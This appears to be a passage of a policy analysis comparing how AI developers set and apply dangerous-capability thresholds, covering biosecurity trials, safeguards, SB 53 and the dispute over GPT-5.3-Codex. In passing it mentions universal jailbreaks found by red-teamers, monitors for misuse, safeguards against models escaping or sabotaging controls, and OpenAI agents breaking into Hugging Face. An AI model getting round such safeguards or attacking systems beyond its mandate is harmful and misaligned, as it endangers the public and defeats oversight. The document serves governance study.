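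The trial can't show that one company judged its model correctly and another didn't, because participants could switch between models. Opus 4 had a precautionary designation and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, but the same group had access to all three. A strong effect from one model could therefore disappear in the group's average. For example, if only Opus 4 helped, and it doubled the success rate of the quarter of the group who relied on it, the whole group would succeed 1.25 times as often, which this trial could not distinguish from no effect.

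As evidence about the whole generation of models, the trial supports the companies that made no designation more than those that did. It gives no reason to think that o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed a threshold for helping novices, and it makes a very large benefit in the laboratory less likely. A company that required proof of danger could cite it to defend leaving o3 below High. But a company with Anthropic's rule would have kept its protections, because the interval still includes a benefit of more than double. The two rules would have led to different decisions even if both companies had known the trial's results in May 2025.

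The trial also covered only part of the path to a weapon. It left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Models of the same period helped much more with work at a computer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. That study was also small, with ten people answering all the written questions and 47 others doing the programming tasks. Like Hong and colleagues' study, it pooled results across models, and only 11% of participants used Opus 4.

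The two studies are compatible if language models help people much more with knowledge and planning than with laboratory work. The level of danger would then depend on whether planning or laboratory work stops most would-be attackers. Anthropic's trial tested written plans, so it was bound to find more uplift than a laboratory trial would. The company's protections for Opus 4 were therefore a precaution in case planning is the harder part.

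Hong and colleagues' results also raise doubts about expert estimates, on which Google DeepMind relied for Deep Think. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without language models and 27% with them. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the models would help. One trial with nine successes can't establish that experts always overestimate uplift, but Google DeepMind had asked its red-teamers for a very similar kind of estimate.

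Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Many participants used the models poorly, and forty per cent never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with more practice, or with later models and better tools, might benefit more. The trial is therefore better evidence about the decisions made in summer 2025 than about any model released since.

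## Whether self-defined thresholds let a developer avoid duties its rivals accept

Claude Opus 4 got stronger protections in May 2025 and o3 didn't. If the companies' rules explain this, a developer with a lenient rule can skip work that a rival has to do for a similar model. How much work it skips depends on what it would have had to do after judging that the model had crossed the threshold, and those requirements also differ between companies.

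### What each biological designation required in 2025

ASL-3 combines a deployment standard with a security standard. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". It put filters on Opus 4 that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. The filters were aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a system's safeguards, and Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for finding them.

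Under the security standard, which covers theft of the model's parameters, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. Employees who need access to the parameters must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access then expires. The company also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the parameters. Because the parameters take up so much space, this limit would slow a thief down and make getting caught more likely. Under the standard, 5–10% of employees were expected to work on security. Anthropic counted 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

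OpenAI requires security controls for a model with High capability in biology, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran all traffic through a two-stage monitor. A fast filter picked out anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model determined whether the user could see the answer. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second stage caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also banned users who sought dangerous help. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions of the product, and OpenAI reports that it patched them all.

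Google DeepMind's framework requires security level 2 on RAND's scale for a model at CBRN Uplift Level 1. In the Deep Think model card, Google DeepMind wrote that its security had "already been aligned" with that level. It therefore would have needed no new security work if it had found that Deep Think had reached the threshold.

| | Anthropic, ASL-3 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
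|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | protection from most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not from states that specifically target the company | a list of practices, such as layered defences, restricted access and outside audits | RAND security level 2 |
| Safeguards against misuse | robust to persistent attempts | enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | a safety case, reviewed internally before general release |
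| Main measures reported in 2025 | over 100 new security controls, real-time filters | monitoring of all agent traffic, bans, rewards for finding jailbreaks | filters and usage monitoring, with security already in place |

The companies define their security duties in different terms (types of attacker, a list of practices and a level on an outside scale), so the texts alone don't show which duty is the most demanding. But the same finding can clearly require much more of one developer than of another. Anthropic had to build a large security programme for ASL-3, although it had done much of that work before it designated Opus 4. A company that releases its models' parameters could have to give up the release. Anthropic notes that its red-teaming requirement may be "difficult or impossible" for such a model to meet.

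These costs can lead two companies to different decisions even if they have identical thresholds and make honest estimates. Suppose each company counts the harm from an unprotected dangerous model as a loss of 100, and adds safeguards when the expected loss exceeds the cost of the safeguards. If safeguards cost one company 2, it adds them once it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. If they cost the other 40, it waits until the chance is above 40%. If both put the chance at 20%, only the first adds safeguards. None of the three companies describes its decisions in these terms, but any company that weighs costs at all will have some incentive to wait for stronger evidence when safeguards cost it more.

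### The avoidance argument

The worry about self-defined thresholds can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Each developer writes its own thresholds, chooses its own tests and decides what the results mean.
2. Finding that a model has reached a threshold costs the developer more than finding that it hasn't.
3. When a model is near a threshold, the evidence supports more than one finding.
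4. Nobody outside the company can overturn its finding.

It follows that a developer can avoid duties that a rival accepts for a similar model, without breaking its own policy.

Most of this was true in 2025. The companies controlled their own findings. At OpenAI, for example, leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI says it can make decisions without the group's participation. The board can reverse a decision, but it is also part of the company. The evidence was ambiguous enough in biology, but less so in cyber, where the early models plainly struggled with realistic attacks. The premise about cost is weakest for Google DeepMind, which had already met its security requirement. The premise about outsiders became weaker in January 2026, when a California law began to hold developers to their published policies.

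The argument shows that developers can avoid duties, but not that any of them tried to, and the record of 2025 is mostly evidence against that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections that they had not shown to be required. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid its duties, it could have kept ChatGPT agent below High on much the same reasoning it had used for o3. OpenAI also counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). This makes avoidance harder, because a model can't stay below the threshold by declining to answer.

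These precautions are good evidence against an accusation of bad faith, but weaker evidence against the argument itself. A company that voluntarily takes a precaution this year can decline to take it next year under the same policy. The precautions also came when safeguards were ready or nearly ready, so they don't show what a developer would do if a finding meant a long delay. Stronger evidence of intent to avoid duties would be a company changing its test after an unwelcome score, or almost always choosing the less burdensome option in close calls. The published cases are too few to show such a pattern, and they are mixed. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the protections after a result that passed, and cleared Sonnet 4 after two inconclusive ones.

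A developer that wanted to avoid duties could word its thresholds narrowly, demand more proof that a model has crossed them, delay that finding, attach weaker consequences to it, or amend its policy.

### Narrow wording and demanding proof

A developer's definition of harm can exclude a danger before anyone runs a test. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to "severe harm", meaning the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law sets a far lower threshold for a catastrophe: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A capability that could plausibly cause at most 500 deaths would matter under the law but could fall outside OpenAI's framework. Narrow definitions are at least easy to spot, because anyone can compare them.

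Letting developers word their thresholds differently also has a benefit. Nobody knew in 2025 how best to define these dangers, and companies with different rules can learn from one another. OpenAI writes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards have a parallel in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. But companies learn less from each other when they don't publish how their rules worked. Google DeepMind changed its biological threshold after Deep Think without showing how the model would have done under the new one, so its rivals learned little from the change.

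A demanding standard of proof is harder to see from outside, because companies can use the same cautious words about very different amounts of evidence. OpenAI used wording similar to Anthropic's rule when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber because it could not "rule out" that the model had reached the threshold. But it did so only after the model had passed all three of its cyber tests, and it called passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. The new one did no better on professional hacking challenges and scored 90% against 87% on the test OpenAI used to measure consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges from that test, so the gap is about one challenge.

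A dangerous model is more likely to stay below the threshold if it must pass every test to cross it. If such a model has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it passes all three only 51% of the time. OpenAI had a reason to require all three, since past attacks that caused severe harm had required all three skills. Still, one company may have waited for much stronger evidence than another before saying it "can't rule out" danger.

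### Late findings and weak consequences

Delaying a finding saves a company work only if its ordinary safeguards apply in the meantime. Google DeepMind left its finding on Deep Think open for more than three months, but it gained little from the delay because it kept extra protections on the model throughout. Anthropic's policy had a similar effect, since it applied the higher level of safeguards by default while a finding was undecided. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, doesn't specify which safeguards apply while the Safety Advisory Group waits for the results of a deep dive it has requested.

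Timing matters more for Critical capability, where OpenAI's duties begin during development. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it "looks awfully like" an internally deployed model had met the Critical criteria for cyber (Fortune, 2026). The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thought a plain reading of OpenAI's framework supported that view. OpenAI rated its models High at the time and announced its first Critical finding, for GPT-6 Astra, about five weeks later.

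If the critics were right, OpenAI was obliged to halt development earlier than it acknowledged. But one break-in is weak evidence that a model can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. The break-in better fits the other Critical criterion, which is that a model can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Whether the attack met this criterion depends on how well defended the target was, how new the method was and what instructions the agents had. OpenAI was in the best position to know all three, but it would also have had to stop work if the criterion was met.

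A developer can also find that its model has crossed a threshold and still owe little as a result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, complains that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". If a company's duty is to minimise risk "sufficiently", the company itself decides what is sufficient.

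In one test of ChatGPT agent's safeguards, for example, OpenAI gave people with scientific training outside biology two one-hour quizzes about making biological weapons, one with the protected agent and one without any language model. The agent raised the average score from 44.7% to 50.5% on one topic and lowered it from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI had decided in advance to look for a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, enough for an average person using the agent to outscore about 73% of people without it. The results gave no sign that the agent's effect was larger than this (p = 0.95 and 0.99).

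The safeguards probably did prevent a large effect. Failing to show that an effect is large doesn't normally show that it is small, but these results come close to doing so because the reverse test would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. However, a product could give moderate help and still pass, and OpenAI chose the threshold for passing. OpenAI accepts that such exercises are an imperfect proxy for real conditions, and it also relied on other evidence.

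Anthropic's security standard is more specific about which attackers it covers, but among insiders it covers only "basic" ones and leaves out "sophisticated" ones. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process the model's parameters or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore doesn't require protection against the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic did add controls that should hinder them, such as the second person's approval, but it could weaken those controls and still claim to meet that part of the standard.

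### Amending the policy

A company can make all of these choices more easily if it can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic released Opus 4 under version 2.2 of its policy, which contained the exception for insiders. A footnote change like this shortly before a release can determine whether a company meets its own standard, but its announcement that it has applied ASL-3 would be worded the same with or without the change.

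Anthropic's 2026 categories, CB-1 and CB-2, reduce its duties by leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons. But Anthropic now applies the lower level of safeguards to new models by default, so it can no longer avoid those safeguards by arguing that a borderline model falls just short.

In April 2025, OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category and stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that many of the risks from persuasion need society-wide solutions. It published a list of the main changes with some of its reasons. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, find that some companies' commitments have weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that without such lists, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable revision from a retreat from earlier commitments.

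In announcing the same revision, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. The full clause in the framework is stricter. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

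The last condition gives little protection by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 20. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 21 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it gets weaker as dangerous models spread, because attackers who can already use the rival's model gain little from OpenAI's. If several companies reason this way, the least careful one sets the level for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several companies do, could collectively weaken standards over time.

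To use the clause, OpenAI would also have to find that a rival's model was High or Critical under OpenAI's own definition. Outsiders can rarely do that from published evidence, as the attempt to apply each rule to the others' models showed, so the requirement of rigorous confirmation is a real obstacle if taken seriously. But OpenAI also considers the risk from rivals' models when it makes its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient, and there it doesn't commit to announcing that this risk made a difference. The clause changes safeguards rather than findings, so it can't explain why o3 was below High.

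### California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

Since 2025, two legal regimes have given developers' own policies some force. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the act requires major AI companies to publish and follow their safety frameworks, and bans misleading statements about compliance. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

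The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria.

SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own threshold, but doesn't require rivals to use the same one. Two companies with equally capable models can both comply even if only one company's framework calls for safeguards. Nolan quotes the founder of the Midas Project as saying that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. This creates a poor incentive, because a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

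The EU's Code of Practice could make companies more consistent, because it sets criteria for what a framework must contain and one office receives the signatories' frameworks. But as Stelling and colleagues describe it, the Code requires each company to have a threshold for dangerous capability without requiring them all to use the same one. xAI's 2026 framework, for example, uses much of the Code's vocabulary but doesn't set out the Code's risk tiers.

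### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release on 5 February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. For models with High cyber capability, the framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour as well as against misuse. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan described the case as a possible first test of the law.

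OpenAI replied that its framework required the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

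The framework's wording partly supports both sides. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI describes the risk from a model that could get around its controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the next column, which lists the duties, requires the safeguards before large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that can't act alone for long is less able to escape or sabotage anything.

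An appendix to the framework supports the Midas Project's view that the duty applies to every model that is High in cyber. The appendix lists ways to show that a High model is safe against misalignment, and one is to show through testing that the model "cannot act autonomously". This option makes more sense under the Midas Project's view, because it would be largely pointless if the duty applied only to models already known to be autonomous.

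On that reading, OpenAI might still have complied if it had good evidence that the model lacked autonomy. But OpenAI admitted that it did not have robust tests for autonomy and had relied on proxies and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI was monitoring its own staff's use of the model and saw little sign of misalignment, but it conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue.

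OpenAI also used two standards of proof for one model. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because the model had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the cautious standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. Calvin, of Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the text, but that does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

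The case partly supports the view that disclosure exposes outliers. OpenAI had published the framework, the designation and its reason for not applying the safeguards, so critics could compare them within a week. But they could do so only after the release, and OpenAI first responded by reinterpreting its own rule.

In May 2026, OpenAI separated its legal commitments from its wider policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is now its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. This document overlaps with the Preparedness Framework only "in some areas". OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and wrote that it includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Separating the documents is reasonable, but it also lets OpenAI choose which voluntary promises become part of its legal framework. Anyone making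 a similar complaint today would have to start from the newer document.

### Common tests and outside review

One proposed remedy is to have every developer run the same tests in the same format. This would avoid the problem seen in 2025, when companies used different formats for the Virology Capabilities Test and their scores were not directly comparable. An outside body could keep the questions secret and give every model the same tools and number of attempts. Common tests would also make it harder for a company to replace a test after an unwelcome result.

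Shared test questions would not make the findings agree. In the invented example, three companies see the same score on one 100-question test and still decide differently. Regulators or the companies would also need to agree on what to do when a result is unclear. A shared default of applying the stronger safeguards until a model's developer can rule out the danger would matter more than shared questions. It would also be more expensive, because imprecise tests would put many harmless models under those safeguards.

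An outside reviewer with access to the unpublished results could check whether a company had applied its threshold as written, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. In 2025, such a reviewer could have seen the grading rubric for Anthropic's planning trial, OpenAI's reasons for placing o3 below High, and the analysis that led Google DeepMind to clear Deep Think. A reviewer who saw all three could also have asked why the companies had treated similar evidence differently.

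Outside bodies already supply some of the evidence, but the developer still decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. US and UK government testers had access to GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that, given 200 tries at each request, succeeded at least once on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI's framework commits the company to outside capability tests only if it decides that a release warrants them, and then only "when available and feasible".

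Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, provide the best systematic evidence that companies could do more. They graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

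Some of the widest gaps are in governance, where the median score was 20% but the best practices combined would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so a reviewer would often have no stated standard to check a finding against.

These grades are evidence about companies' policies, and a company can judge a model well or badly whether its policy is detailed or vague. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, that companies may not do what they have written, and that the scoring involved judgement. They also took their criteria from an earlier proposal that one of them had helped write. The combined score of 54% shows only that each practice is feasible for some company. If one company scores 80% on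 auditing and zero on risk limits, and another does the reverse, each averages 40% and the combined score is 80%, but neither has shown that it can do both.

Review could delay releases, and a reviewer that depended on the companies for money or access might be reluctant to contradict them. If every company had to satisfy the same reviewer, they might all make the same mistake, which is the best argument for keeping some variety in the rules.

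Companies could get some of the benefit without a reviewer by stating in advance which result would change their finding, setting a deadline for resolving an open finding, and applying both the old and the new rule to the next model whenever they amend a threshold. These steps would not settle what an ambiguous rule means, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Someone other than the developer would still have to interpret such a rule, preferably before the release.
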